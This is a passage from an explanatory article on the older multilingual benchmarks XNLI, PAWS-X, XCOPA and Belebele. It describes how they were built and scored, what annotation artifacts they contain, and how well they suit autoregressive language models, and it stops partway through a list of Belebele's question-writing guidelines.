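# XNLI, XCOPA, PAWS-X and Belebele: what older multilingual benchmarks cover, how they are scored, and how well they suit autoregressive language models

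## Why the benchmarks were built and what kind of model they assumed

XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and Belebele are test sets that measure how well a language model understands languages other than English. Each contains the same questions in every language it covers and permits only a fixed set of answers, so the score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Researchers published the four between 2018 and 2023, as the usual kind of language model changed from one that sorts text into categories to one that writes text. The three older tests were designed for models that sort text.

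An XNLI item is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. PAWS-X also uses sentence pairs, but the model decides whether the two mean the same thing. In XCOPA, the model picks the more likely of two causes or results of an event. Belebele is a reading test with a short passage, a question and four possible answers.

| Benchmark | Year | Task | Languages | Test items per language | Options | Chance level |
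|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 2018 | Natural language inference | 15 | 5,010 | 3 | 33.3% |
| PAWS-X | 2019 | Paraphrase identification | 7 | 2,000 | 2 | 50% |
| XCOPA | 2020 | Causal commonsense reasoning | 11 | 500 | 2 | 50% |
| Belebele | 2023 | Reading comprehension | 122 variants | 900 | 4 | 25% |

The chance level is the average accuracy of random guessing. Belebele's 122 variants cover 115 distinct languages, because seven languages appear in two scripts. XCOPA's eleven languages do not include English, so getting an English score requires adding COPA, the English dataset it is based on.

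All four datasets are parallel, meaning they contain the same items translated into each language. If a model scores 80% in French and 60% in Swahili, the gap should therefore come from the language, provided the translators kept the difficulty constant.

### Labelled data in one language

A classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answer. In 2018 English had nearly a million labelled sentence pairs for natural language inference, while most other languages had few or none. Companies with international products needed systems that worked in many languages, but Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, considered it unrealistic to annotate data in every language. The alternative was cross-lingual transfer, in which a system trains on a task in one language, usually English, and then performs the same task in others.

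Testing whether transfer works in Swahili requires a Swahili test set but no Swahili training set, which makes the project affordable. XNLI has 7,500 items per language, 2,490 for development and 5,010 for testing, and its training data is an existing English collection of 392,702 pairs. Earlier work had mostly relied on a dataset of Reuters news documents to be classified by topic, which had badly unbalanced classes and no development set in the target language.

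Machine translation offered two ways around the shortage. In translate-train, a translation system converts the English training data into the target language, and a classifier trains on the result. This requires training and maintaining a separate classifier for each language. In translate-test, the system translates each test item into English for an English classifier, so every incoming text has to be translated at the time of use. With both methods, translation errors end up in the text the classifier trains on or classifies.

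Translation baselines were still hard to beat. Conneau and colleagues got their best result in every non-English language from translate-test. In Swahili it reached 61.8%, against 58.2% for translate-train and 55.7% for their best multilingual encoder; the English score was 73.7%. *XCOPA* (2020) found the same ordering, with multilingual models fine-tuned on English data scoring well below an English model given translated test items. Translate-test has been an awkward baseline for multilingual models ever since. One that scores below it may be cheaper to run, but is less accurate than an English model paired with a translator.

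### How an encoder answers an item

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word becomes several. Vocabularies range from about 30,000 tokens in the original English BERT to 250,000 in the multilingual XLM-R. Words from languages that were scarce in the tokenizer's training text tend to break into many short fragments, down to single bytes in some models.

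An encoder model reads the whole text at once and turns it into vectors, which are lists of numbers, but does not write text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the procedure that most later encoders follow. One XNLI item, for example, pairs the sentence "You don't have to stay there" with "You can leave".

1. The tokenizer cuts both sentences into tokens and packs them into one sequence, with a special classification token in front and a separator between the sentences.
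2. The encoder computes a vector for every token. Each vector depends on the entire sequence, on what comes after the token as well as what comes before. The vector at the classification token, *C*, serves as a summary of the pair. In the smaller BERT it has *H* = 768 numbers.
3. A classification head, a small trained layer on top of the encoder, multiplies *C* by a table of weights *W* with one row per label. With *K* labels this gives *K* scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ.
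4. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by the rule *p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction would become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the answer would be entailment.

For XNLI, the head adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to a model of 110 million. Training on the labelled English pairs (fine-tuning) adjusts both these weights and the encoder's. Each label is represented only by a row of *W*, so the computation doesn't use the word "entailment". One of the three rows gets the highest score for any input, so the output is always a valid label.

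XCOPA and Belebele need a small change because their answer options differ from item to item, so a fixed row per label would be meaningless. The head instead gives each option in its context a single score, and the softmax runs across the options.

A head trained on English works in Swahili to the extent that the encoder gives a Swahili sentence nearly the same vector as its English translation, so that both fall on the same side of the boundaries the head has learned. Conneau and colleagues' 2018 system encoded the two sentences of a pair separately, as *u* and *v*, and gave the classifier both vectors along with their difference and product. To make the vectors match across languages, they trained another encoder for each new language to copy the English encoder's vectors on translated sentences. They had up to two million such sentences for most languages but only 42,000 for Swahili, which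 partly explains the weak Swahili score.

Multilingual BERT and XLM-R achieved much of this closeness without translated sentences. Each is a single encoder that learned from text in about a hundred languages by predicting hidden tokens from the context on both sides. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R, reported classification gains of up to 23 percentage points over multilingual BERT for languages with little text.

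### The suites that made these tests standard

*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) combined nine tasks in 40 languages into one benchmark with a public leaderboard. XNLI and PAWS-X were its two classification tasks. The name stands for "Cross-lingual TRansfer Evaluation of Multilingual Encoders", so the benchmark was intended for encoder models. It followed the 2018 method of fine-tuning on English and testing on the other languages, and each task had to be trainable on a single graphics processor in under a day.

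Their baselines also show how direct transfer now compared with translation. On XNLI, multilingual BERT scored 65.4% when trained on English alone and 74.6% with translate-train, a fair comparison because the model is the same. XLM-R scored 79.2% by direct transfer, against 76.8% for translate-test, but this comparison is less fair because the translate-test system used the older English BERT. Estimated human accuracy, based on the English data, was 92.8%. Hu and colleagues had already noticed that scores on XNLI and PAWS-X varied fairly little across languages, and that the gap to English was smaller than on the other tasks, which suggested less room for progress.

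Within weeks, Microsoft researchers published a rival suite, *XGLUE* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), which combined eleven tasks in 19 languages, again with training data only in English. It included all of XNLI and four of the seven PAWS-X languages, and added two tasks in which the model has to write text. XCOPA joined the standard set a year later through XTREME-R, the successor to XTREME, as Gurgurov (2026) records in the dataset catalogue *Multilingual NLP Benchmarks*. From then on, anyone releasing a multilingual encoder had a ready-made list of tests to run and a table of earlier models' results for comparison.

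### How an autoregressive model differs

An autoregressive language model, also called a generative or decoder model, predicts text one token at a time from what came before. Tokens go in, and out comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a longer text is the product of these steps:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

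To write, the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The last step is also a softmax, but over the vocabulary rather than a set of labels. XGLM, a multilingual model from *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021), has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, while an XNLI classification head has three outputs, one per label. XGLM has no output reserved for the label "entailment", so someone has to turn the item into a text prompt and decide how to get an answer from the probabilities or the written reply.

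As a result, a model that has to write out its answer may not give a valid one. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *The BELEBELE Benchmark* that such a model can score below the 25% chance level, because a reply that matches none of the options is counted as wrong. When they machine-translated the instructions for one chat model into the language of the test, its accuracy fell below chance in around 25 languages.

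The architecture does not require this way of working. The first GPT model was autoregressive, and its developers fine-tuned it for each task much as one would an encoder. Practice changed with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left its weights unchanged and specified every task through the prompt. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, followed by the item to solve. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples. They conceded that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form of answer is wanted without an example. GPT-3 did badly on some tasks, including natural language inference, which is the task in XNLI.

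How one prompts also depends on the model's training. A base model has only learned to predict text, so examples help show it the pattern to continue. An instruction-tuned model was further trained to follow requests, so a plain instruction may be enough. Bandarkar and colleagues gave base models such as Llama 2 five solved examples, and gave chat models an instruction asking for the letter of the right option.

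Translate-test remained useful with autoregressive models. Across 91 languages, the chat version of Llama 2 averaged 44.1% on Belebele in the original language and 57.1% after machine translation into English.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

"Zero-shot" has different meanings in the older and newer literature reporting results on these benchmarks. For Hu and colleagues, zero-shot cross-lingual transfer means that the model has had no labelled data in the target language, though it may have had any amount in English (392,702 examples for XNLI). For a generative model, zero-shot means that the prompt contains no solved examples, which is how the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term.

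XLM-R's 79.2% on XNLI and the 46.3% that Lin and colleagues report for the largest XGLM are both called zero-shot scores, but XLM-R had been trained extensively on the task and XGLM had not been trained on it at all. Without that explanation, the gap makes the generative model look incapable of the task. Some of the gap may still reflect a real difference in ability, but these figures alone cannot show how much.

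"Few-shot" has the same problem. In *XTREME* it refers to fine-tuning on 1,000 examples in the target language, far more than anyone would have put in a GPT-3 prompt. Bandarkar and colleagues took the five examples in their prompts from English data, so a five-shot Llama 2 score in Khmer is also zero-shot in the sense that none of the examples is in Khmer. Brown and colleagues noted in a footnote that "zero-shot transfer" is potentially ambiguous. It is safer to use "zero-shot transfer" only for the encoder sense and "zero-shot prompting" for the other.

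### Encoders in 2026

People still build encoders and test them as they did in 2018. In *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026) used XLM-R as their main model, seven years after its release, and repeated part of the work on mmBERT, a much newer multilingual encoder. They fine-tuned on English and tested in 65 languages on three tasks, including natural language inference. Before they applied their own method, XLM-R averaged 65.5% on inference, and Gemma 2, an autoregressive model about sixteen times its size, averaged 63.3%. They only had the resources to train Gemma through small add-on layers, so the near-tie is only weak evidence of which design is better.

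Encoders persist partly because they are fast, classifying a text in a single pass. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts specialised decision models of this sort at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large generative model. Nguyen and colleagues had another reason for staying with classification: no large generative benchmarks covered enough of the low-resource languages they wanted to study.

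## XNLI and PAWS-X: assigning a label to a pair of sentences

XNLI and PAWS-X both use pairs of sentences, but the order matters only in XNLI. In XNLI, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis, and the label describes what the premise implies about the hypothesis.

### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

XNLI takes its definitions from MultiNLI, the English dataset it extends. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) gave crowd workers one sentence at a time and asked them to write three more: one "definitely correct" about the situation, one that "might be correct" and one "definitely incorrect". The given sentence became the premise, and the new ones became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively.

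Conneau and colleagues print an example of each label from XNLI. In their paper, the neutral item below is in German and the contradiction is in Russian.

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | You don't have to stay there. | You can leave. |
| Neutral | During the Depression it was the poorest area, close to starvation. | The Great Depression lasted more than ten years. |
| Contradiction | We have been doing this for 85 years. | We have only just started doing this. |

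The neutral item shows how much the label depends on the annotator. The premise does not include how long the Depression lasted, but this is historical record, and the instructions allowed workers to use their knowledge of the world. A worker who was sure of the dates could reasonably have picked a different label.

The contradiction holds only if "we" and "this" refer to the same people and the same activity in both sentences, which annotators normally assume. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) calls a pair ambiguous if its label depends on this assumption, and neutral if the sentences contain enough information to show that one has no bearing on the other. Among 1,143 pairs of a claim and an evidence sentence, the researchers counted 905 neutral and 135 ambiguous ones. XNLI has no separate label for ambiguous pairs.

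### Building XNLI

MultiNLI's test labels were private, so Conneau and colleagues collected new English items by the same procedure. They sampled 250 sentences from each of ten text sources, including telephone conversations, government documents, fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission. All the fiction comes from one novel, *Captain Blood* (1922). Workers from the MultiNLI project wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, for 750 items per source and 7,500 in total.

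Four other workers then labelled each pair, making five votes with the label its writer had intended. The majority label became the official one. At least three votes agreed in 93% of cases. The remaining 7% must have split two, two and one, and the researchers kept these pairs in the dataset with a special mark. In MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues found no majority for 1.8% of the pairs they checked, and a unanimous vote for 58.2%.

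Professional translators then put the English items into Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. The researchers copied the English labels to every translation, so nobody voted again on the full set in any other language. Including English, the dataset has 112,500 labelled pairs. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) adds a Myanmar-language version.

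Conneau and colleagues chose translation over writing new hypotheses in each language because speakers of different languages might interpret the instructions differently, and the effects would be hard to separate from differences between the languages themselves. Translation also meant they didn't have to train new workers for each language. They accepted that XNLI would not capture cultural differences, so a Swahili item may be about an American telephone call or travel guide. They translated the two sentences of each pair separately, which also had side effects on the items.

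### The first results on XNLI

The best sentence-encoder system in the original paper, which used a separate encoder for each language, scored 73.7% in English. Its scores in the other languages ranged from 55.7% (Swahili) to 68.9% (Greek).

A simpler system represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which discards word order. It still scored 64.5% in English and between 50.4% and 61.0% in the other languages, so much of these early systems' accuracy on XNLI didn't depend on word order.

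Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, replaced the separate encoders with a single one for 93 languages, trained on 223 million translated sentence pairs. Their English score was almost the same, at 73.9%, but Swahili rose to 62.2% and Urdu from 58.4% to 61.0%. They had 173,000 translated sentences for Swahili, about four times as many as Conneau and colleagues. So at least some of the original gap between languages came from how the encoders were trained and how much data was used.

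Since the items are parallel, one can also check whether a model gets the same ones right in each language. Hu and colleagues did this for multilingual BERT on the development set. Of the items it classified correctly in English, it got 71.8% right in another language, on average. On the items it got wrong in English, its accuracy in the other language was about that of random guessing. Its answers in the two languages agreed 68.3% of the time.

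### What the hypothesis gives away

Someone who has to write a false sentence quickly will often insert a "not". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how well such habits predict the label. They trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on text from the same sources as its training data and 52.3% on text from other sources, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are image captions, it scored 67.0%.

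The writers' habits differed by label. A set of hypotheses from SNLI, all written for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock, shows the typical pattern:

- The entailed hypothesis is vaguer than the premise: there are "at least three people" on the dock.
- The neutral one adds a motive, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family.
- The contradiction adds a negation: she is not taking money for any of them.

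In MultiNLI, words such as "some" and "various" are associated with entailment, "because" and "popular" with neutral, and "no", "never" and "nothing" with contradiction. No single word is very common, but together they are enough to classify over half the items. Negation is particularly rare in entailed hypotheses. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 1,521 entailed hypotheses containing one of four negation words in a training set of 206,175 pairs. Roughly a third of the pairs are entailments, so this is only about 2% of entailed hypotheses.

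Stronger models depended on these cues too. Of the models Gururangan and colleagues tried that read both sentences, the best scored 87.6% on the test items the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 64.1% on those it got wrong. They point out that the cues don't make any individual item wrong, since a contradiction containing "never" is still a contradiction, but the writers produced too many items of the same kind. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) later confirmed that models do well on MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone.

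XNLI has the same weakness in every language. Conneau and colleagues report that a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two strongest cues for contradiction in all fifteen languages. They accept such cues as unavoidable in this kind of data. They also cite the 53% result, but mistakenly describe it as the score of a model that sees only the premise. Such a model could hardly beat chance, because workers wrote hypotheses for all three labels for every premise.

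Translation may weaken the cues, but it doesn't remove them. *AmericasNLI* (2021), a related test for low-resource languages, reports hypothesis-only scores of up to 44.23%, well above the 33.3% chance level. Nearly all the models that worked directly in those languages scored higher when given both sentences, so they had learned something beyond the cues.

An XNLI score in the low fifties is therefore weak evidence that a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI compares the two sentences. The 55.7% in Swahili is only slightly above the accuracy reached in English from the hypotheses alone. A generative model that is only prompted has no such training set to learn the cues from, and *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024) counts this as an advantage of prompting. Part of the gap between XLM-R's 79.2% and XGLM's 46.3% may therefore come from XLM-R having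 learned how crowd workers write.

### Why swapped words defeat word overlap

PAWS-X is based on PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), an English dataset whose name stands for "Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling". In the paper's opening example, "flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "flights to Florida from NYC" but not "flights from Florida to New York", which reverses the direction.

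A simple way to compare texts is to count how often each word occurs in each, which gives two lists of counts **a** and **b**, and to compute their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ *a*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ *b*ᵢ²)

The original phrase and the reversed one contain the same six words, so their similarity is 1, the maximum. The true paraphrase has five words and shares four of them with the original, so their similarity is 4 / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.73. Because the reversed phrase scores higher than the true paraphrase, no cut-off can classify both pairs correctly.

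Earlier datasets rarely exposed the problem. In a large collection of question pairs from Quora, about 1,000 pairs used identical words, and only 20% of those were not paraphrases. A system trained on this collection could safely treat high word overlap as a "yes". BERT fine-tuned on the Quora data scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. That is little better than answering "yes" every time, since 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases. After further training on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, BERT reached 85.0%. The same extra data raised the score of a bag-of-words model, which represents a sentence by its words and short word sequences, from 29.0% to 30.0%.

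Zhang and colleagues produced the pairs mostly by machine and had people check them:

1. A program tagged each word in a sentence by its grammatical type and rearranged words of the same type, such as two place names. A language model picked the most natural result, and the program dropped it if it was much less probable than the original.
2. Swapping mostly changes the meaning: 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. To get enough positive examples, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, which often reorders a sentence without changing its meaning. About 95% of these pairs were paraphrases.
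3. Human annotators corrected or rejected the swapped sentences. Five raters then voted yes or no on whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.
4. Finally, they combined swapped and back-translated versions of the same sentence into new pairs and worked out the labels from the votes. If a swap had changed the meaning and the back-translation had not, for example, the two versions were not paraphrases of each other.

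The Wikipedia part has 49,401 training pairs and 8,000 each for development and testing. Overall, 44.2% are paraphrases.

### From PAWS to PAWS-X

For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) sampled 4,000 of the Wikipedia evaluation pairs and had professional translators translate them into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Repeating the swapping procedure in each language instead would have required good grammatical taggers for all six. The pairs are split evenly between development and testing. As with XNLI, the translations keep the English labels, and the training data in other languages is machine-translated.

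The translators could not translate some sentences, such as "It said that Easipower was", which were probably artifacts of the generation process. That left 23,659 human-translated pairs, with between 1,946 and 1,999 test pairs per language, slightly below the nominal 2,000. The body of the paper once gives the total as 23,459, but this is a misprint, because its counts of 11,815 development pairs and 11,844 test pairs add up to 23,659.

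Paraphrases make up 45.4% of the PAWS-X test pairs, so a system that always answers "no" scores 54.6%. This makes the 50% chance level too low a baseline. XNLI has less of this problem because workers wrote equal numbers of hypotheses for its three labels.

The table gives average accuracy over the six translated languages. ESIM is an older neural network that processes the words of each sentence in order. "All languages" means training on the English data and all its translations together.

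| Model | English training only | Translate-test | Translate-train | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | – | 55.2% | 52.7% | – |
| ESIM | – | 63.9% | 61.7% | – |
| Multilingual BERT | 78.6% | 82.3% | 84.2% | 87.2% |

On PAWS-X, the bag-of-words model does about as well as always answering "no", as the designers intended. Ignoring word order lowers scores much more on PAWS-X than on XNLI. In English, the bag-of-words model scored 55.8% on PAWS-X and BERT scored 93.5%, whereas on XNLI, averaged word vectors came within ten points of the best encoder.

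Transfer from English worked less well for more distant languages. Multilingual BERT trained only on English scored between 82.2% and 86.0% in the three European languages, but between 70.5% and 75.8% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the grammar of these three languages differs more from English and names change more in translation. Their best system classified 61.7% of the test items correctly in all seven languages and got only 32 items wrong in all seven. Most of those 32 were difficult or ambiguous, and some had an incorrect label.

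Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) dropped PAWS-X from *XTREME-R* because recent models had left less room for improvement and its few languages were not very diverse, but they kept XNLI. Choenni and colleagues object that nobody should call a task solved when most languages have never had a test for it. That is a fair point about paraphrase identification, but it doesn't make the seven-language test any more useful for comparing strong models. All seven languages have plenty of training text, so success in them is a poor guide to performance in languages such as Swahili or Quechua.

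The two datasets also test different aspects of sentence understanding. Williams and colleagues list word meaning, quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity among the things an inference model must handle. XNLI items draw on all of these, but the benchmark has no separate score for any of them. PAWS-X is narrower and mainly tests whether a model can tell if a change in structure changes the meaning. Because its pairs share most of their words by design, it can't show whether a model recognises a paraphrase in entirely different words. It is limited to single sentences from Wikipedia. Neither test requires the model to follow an argument over several paragraphs or to write anything in the language being tested.

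### Labels that ordinary text does not contain

Labels such as "neutral" and "not a paraphrase" are annotators' categories, and they rarely follow a pair of sentences outside datasets and discussions of logic. A novel might well follow "You don't have to stay there" with "You can leave", but not with the word "entailment". An encyclopedia doesn't print two versions of a sentence and then state that they are not paraphrases. This made no difference to an encoder with a classification head, which learned from thousands of examples which output to give for each kind of pair. It matters for an autoregressive model, which has learned what text tends to follow other text.

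"Neutral" is the harder of the two to explain to a model, because it covers every pair the other labels don't. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, note that some datasets defined it for annotators as "neither" and others as "might be correct". Annotators also agree on it least. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it is the most common label among pairs with less than 80% agreement and the least common among pairs with full agreement.

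Nighojkar and colleagues argue that the neutral label combines two judgements, because an annotator may see no good reason for either entailment or contradiction, or good reasons for both. They trained five encoders with four labels instead of three, dividing the pairs in various ways. The models did worst when all disputed pairs went into a single "disagreement" class, and better when the researchers split neutral pairs by level of agreement. This supports treating disputed neutral pairs as a separate category, though the researchers had to infer the annotators' reasons from their votes because none of the datasets had asked for them.

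*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that the form of a task affects how well generative models perform. Wei and colleagues trained a 137-billion-parameter model to follow instructions on a range of tasks, then tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. For the inference test, they also left out paraphrasing because it was too similar. The training greatly improved results on natural language inference, but it improved results on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence. Wei and colleagues explain that an instruction adds little when the task already looks like continuing a text. For inference, the prompt has to specify what relation to look for and what to call it, so a low score may mean that the model failed to follow the prompt.

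Even instruction-tuned models can have trouble with XNLI's "neutral" label. Choenni and colleagues found that the multilingual models BLOOMz and Aya failed to predict it, so they merged it with "contradiction" and asked only whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Because the three original labels are equally common, always answering "no" scores about 67% on this version, twice the chance level of the original task. Choenni and colleagues could not use PAWS-X for these two models at all, because it had been part of their instruction training.

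## XCOPA and Belebele: choosing the right answer among several

The answer options in XCOPA and Belebele are sentences or phrases rather than labels. This should suit an autoregressive model better, because an option such as "She lost her appetite" could plausibly follow the rest of the item.

### Causes and results in XCOPA

An XCOPA item consists of a premise, a question and two options. The question is always either "What was the cause?" or "What happened as a result?" One item has the premise "The girl found a bug in her cereal", asks for the result and offers these options:

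- She poured milk in the bowl.
- She lost her appetite.

Pouring milk on cereal is ordinary, but finding a bug wouldn't lead to it. In XNLI, both sentences about the girl would probably be labelled neutral. Choosing between them requires knowing how people feel about insects in their food, which the text leaves out. Another item asks for the cause of red and puffy eyes, and the options are "I was sobbing" and "I was laughing". Laughing can make eyes water too, so the model has to pick the more plausible option rather than rule out an impossible one.

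XCOPA's items come from COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), an English dataset of 1,000 items published in 2011. Translators put 600 of them into eleven languages, with 100 for validation (tuning a model's settings) and 500 for testing. The other 400 exist only in English and serve as training data. The researchers chose the languages for variety, one from each of eleven families. Two of them, Haitian Creole and Eastern Apurímac Quechua, were missing from the training text of both multilingual BERT and XLM-R.

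### One translator per language

The XCOPA researchers first tried crowdsourcing the translations, but the results were poor. They then hired one translator for each language, a native speaker with fluent English and at least an undergraduate education. Each translator finished all 600 items in 12 to 20 hours, or at most two minutes per item. At an average of £15 an hour, translation into each language cost roughly £180 to £300.

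Before translating each item, the translator chose an answer to the English version, which gave eleven independent votes per item. On the test set, 2.4% of the votes differed from the majority, ranging from none in Indonesian to 5.2% in Quechua. Some disagreements were cultural. For example, one item asks whether a judge pounded the gavel because the courtroom was in uproar or because the jury announced its verdict, and it helps to know how American trials work. Most of the disputed items were ambiguous regardless of culture. In one, a detective who reveals an anomaly in a case might either scrap his theory or finalise it. The researchers kept the majority answer in such cases.

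The translators voted on the English text, so their agreement doesn't show that the translated items still have the same answers. The researchers checked this only in Italian, where four native speakers labelled the translated items. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.92, as high as the translators' agreement on the English items. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

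Translators could replace concepts that would be unfamiliar to speakers of their language, as long as the replacement played the same causal role. "Faucet" became "pipe" in Tamil and Haitian Creole, and the guidelines suggest santol, a tropical fruit, as a possible replacement for a peach. Translators could also paraphrase the concept or use a loan word. The paper's main text ranks paraphrase first and loan words last, but the guidelines in its appendix rank loan words first and substitution last, so it is hard to tell how far the items in different languages depart from the English ones.

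The guidelines were stricter about anything that could give away or hide the answer. If an English word appeared in both the premise and an option, the translator had to translate it with the same word in both places. Translators also had to preserve the order and duration of events. This was difficult in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese, which have no grammatical tense, so for those languages the researchers preferred natural sentences that leave the timing to context.

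### Scoring each option separately

To test encoder models, the researchers paired the premise and question with each option in turn. The encoder turned each pairing into a vector **x**ᵢ, and a small network turned the vector into a single score:

*ŷ*ᵢ = **W**ₒ tanh(**W**ₕ**x**ᵢ + **b**ₕ)

**W**ₕ is a square table of weights, **b**ₕ is a list of numbers added to the result, and tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. **W**ₒ has only one row, so multiplying by it leaves one number, the option's score. Softmax then turns the options' scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.2 become 0.73 and 0.27. The same weights score every option, so the network can handle any number of them. The researchers needed this flexibility because they first trained most of their models on SocialIQA, a set of about 33,000 English questions about social situations, each with three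 options. They added this step because 400 COPA items are very little training data.

Trained only on COPA, XLM-R Large averaged 52.4% across the eleven languages, close to the 50% chance level. Training only on SocialIQA gave 68.4%. The best result, 69.1%, came from training on both datasets and using the 100 validation items in each target language to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. All the training items were in English, but the best result isn't quite zero-shot transfer, because the tuning used labelled items in the target language.

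The average also combines very different results. The same model scored 84.2% in English, 79.8% in Indonesian and 59.2% in Swahili. In Haitian Creole and Quechua it scored 52.8% and 52.0%, about the same as guessing.

### What the options give away

If the task tests reasoning about causes, a model that isn't given the premise should do no better than chance. The XCOPA paper tested this by hiding the premise and, in a separate run, hiding the question, which specifies whether to choose a cause or a result. Both tests covered English and nine of XCOPA's eleven languages, leaving out Haitian Creole and Quechua.

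| Language | Full item | Question hidden | Premise hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.2% | 76.2% | 63.0% |
| Chinese | 78.6% | 70.8% | 63.2% |
| Italian | 72.6% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
| Swahili | 59.2% | 59.0% | 56.0% |

With the premise hidden, scores in the nine languages ranged from 56.0% in Swahili to 63.2% in Chinese. The researchers call this "not much better than chance" and conclude that the task requires causal reasoning over all parts of the item.

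That conclusion is too strong. Someone guessing on 500 items would reach 56% less than once in a hundred attempts and almost never reach 63%, so the options must contain usable hints. In Swahili, the model scored only 3.2 points higher with the full item than with the options alone, so its 59.2% is weak evidence that it used the premise. The evidence is stronger in English and Chinese, where the premise added 21 and 15 points. Hiding the question made no real difference in Italian or Swahili.

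English COPA has some of these hints too. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 59.6% when trained on the two options without the premise. The paper traces this to small words. In 21.2% of the training items, "a" occurs in only one of the two options, and in 57.5% of those cases that option is correct. "The" occurs more often in the wrong option.

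They then split the test set into 190 easy items, which the options-only model consistently got right, and 310 hard ones. BERT fine-tuned on the original training data scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones. To remove the hints from the training data, they wrote a second premise for every item that made the other option correct. In one pair, the options are "I bleached the shirt", which explains why a stain came out, and "I patched the shirt", which explains why a hole is gone. After training on both versions, BERT scored about the same on easy and hard items (74.7% and 74.4%), so it had relied on the hints when they were available but could do much of the task without them.

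Small words can't fully explain the XCOPA results, because Chinese has no articles and yet had the highest score when the premise was hidden. Perhaps the right options also tend to describe more likely events, and translation would preserve that pattern.

In another test, *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) kept the premise but shuffled the words within each option, and RoBERTa still averaged 78% on English COPA. The paper takes this as evidence of superficial cues linking the premise and the options. This result is less damaging than the options-only one, because COPA sentences are so short that a person could also solve many items from the shuffled words. If a man has broken his toe, "hammer", "dropped" and "foot" are enough to suggest the cause, and knowing that hammers hurt feet is part of the common sense COPA is supposed to test.

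As with XNLI, a generative model that is only prompted cannot learn such hints, but it might still pick an option because the sentence is common, whatever the premise.

### Writing Belebele's questions

One Belebele passage explains that flying helped insects escape their enemies and find food and mates, and that most insects can fold back their wings, which gives them more small places to hide. The question is what the ability to fold back their wings increases: food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates or flight speed. The passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so a reader who only looks for familiar words could pick any of the four. To choose "hiding spaces" with confidence, a reader has to understand three sentences.

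Belebele's passages come from FLORES-200, a machine translation benchmark. Its developers took English passages from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, which are wiki projects for news, children's books and travel guides, and experienced translators put them into about 200 languages. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore already had human translations of nearly all the reading material they needed. They used 488 passages, averaging 79 words. Of these, 412 have two questions and 76 have one, for a total of 900 questions.

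Annotators at a language-services company wrote the questions and options in English. Good wrong answers are the hard part, because they must be tempting without being defensible. The guidelines included these rules:

- Most or all of the options should be plausible enough that the reader has to understand the whole passage.
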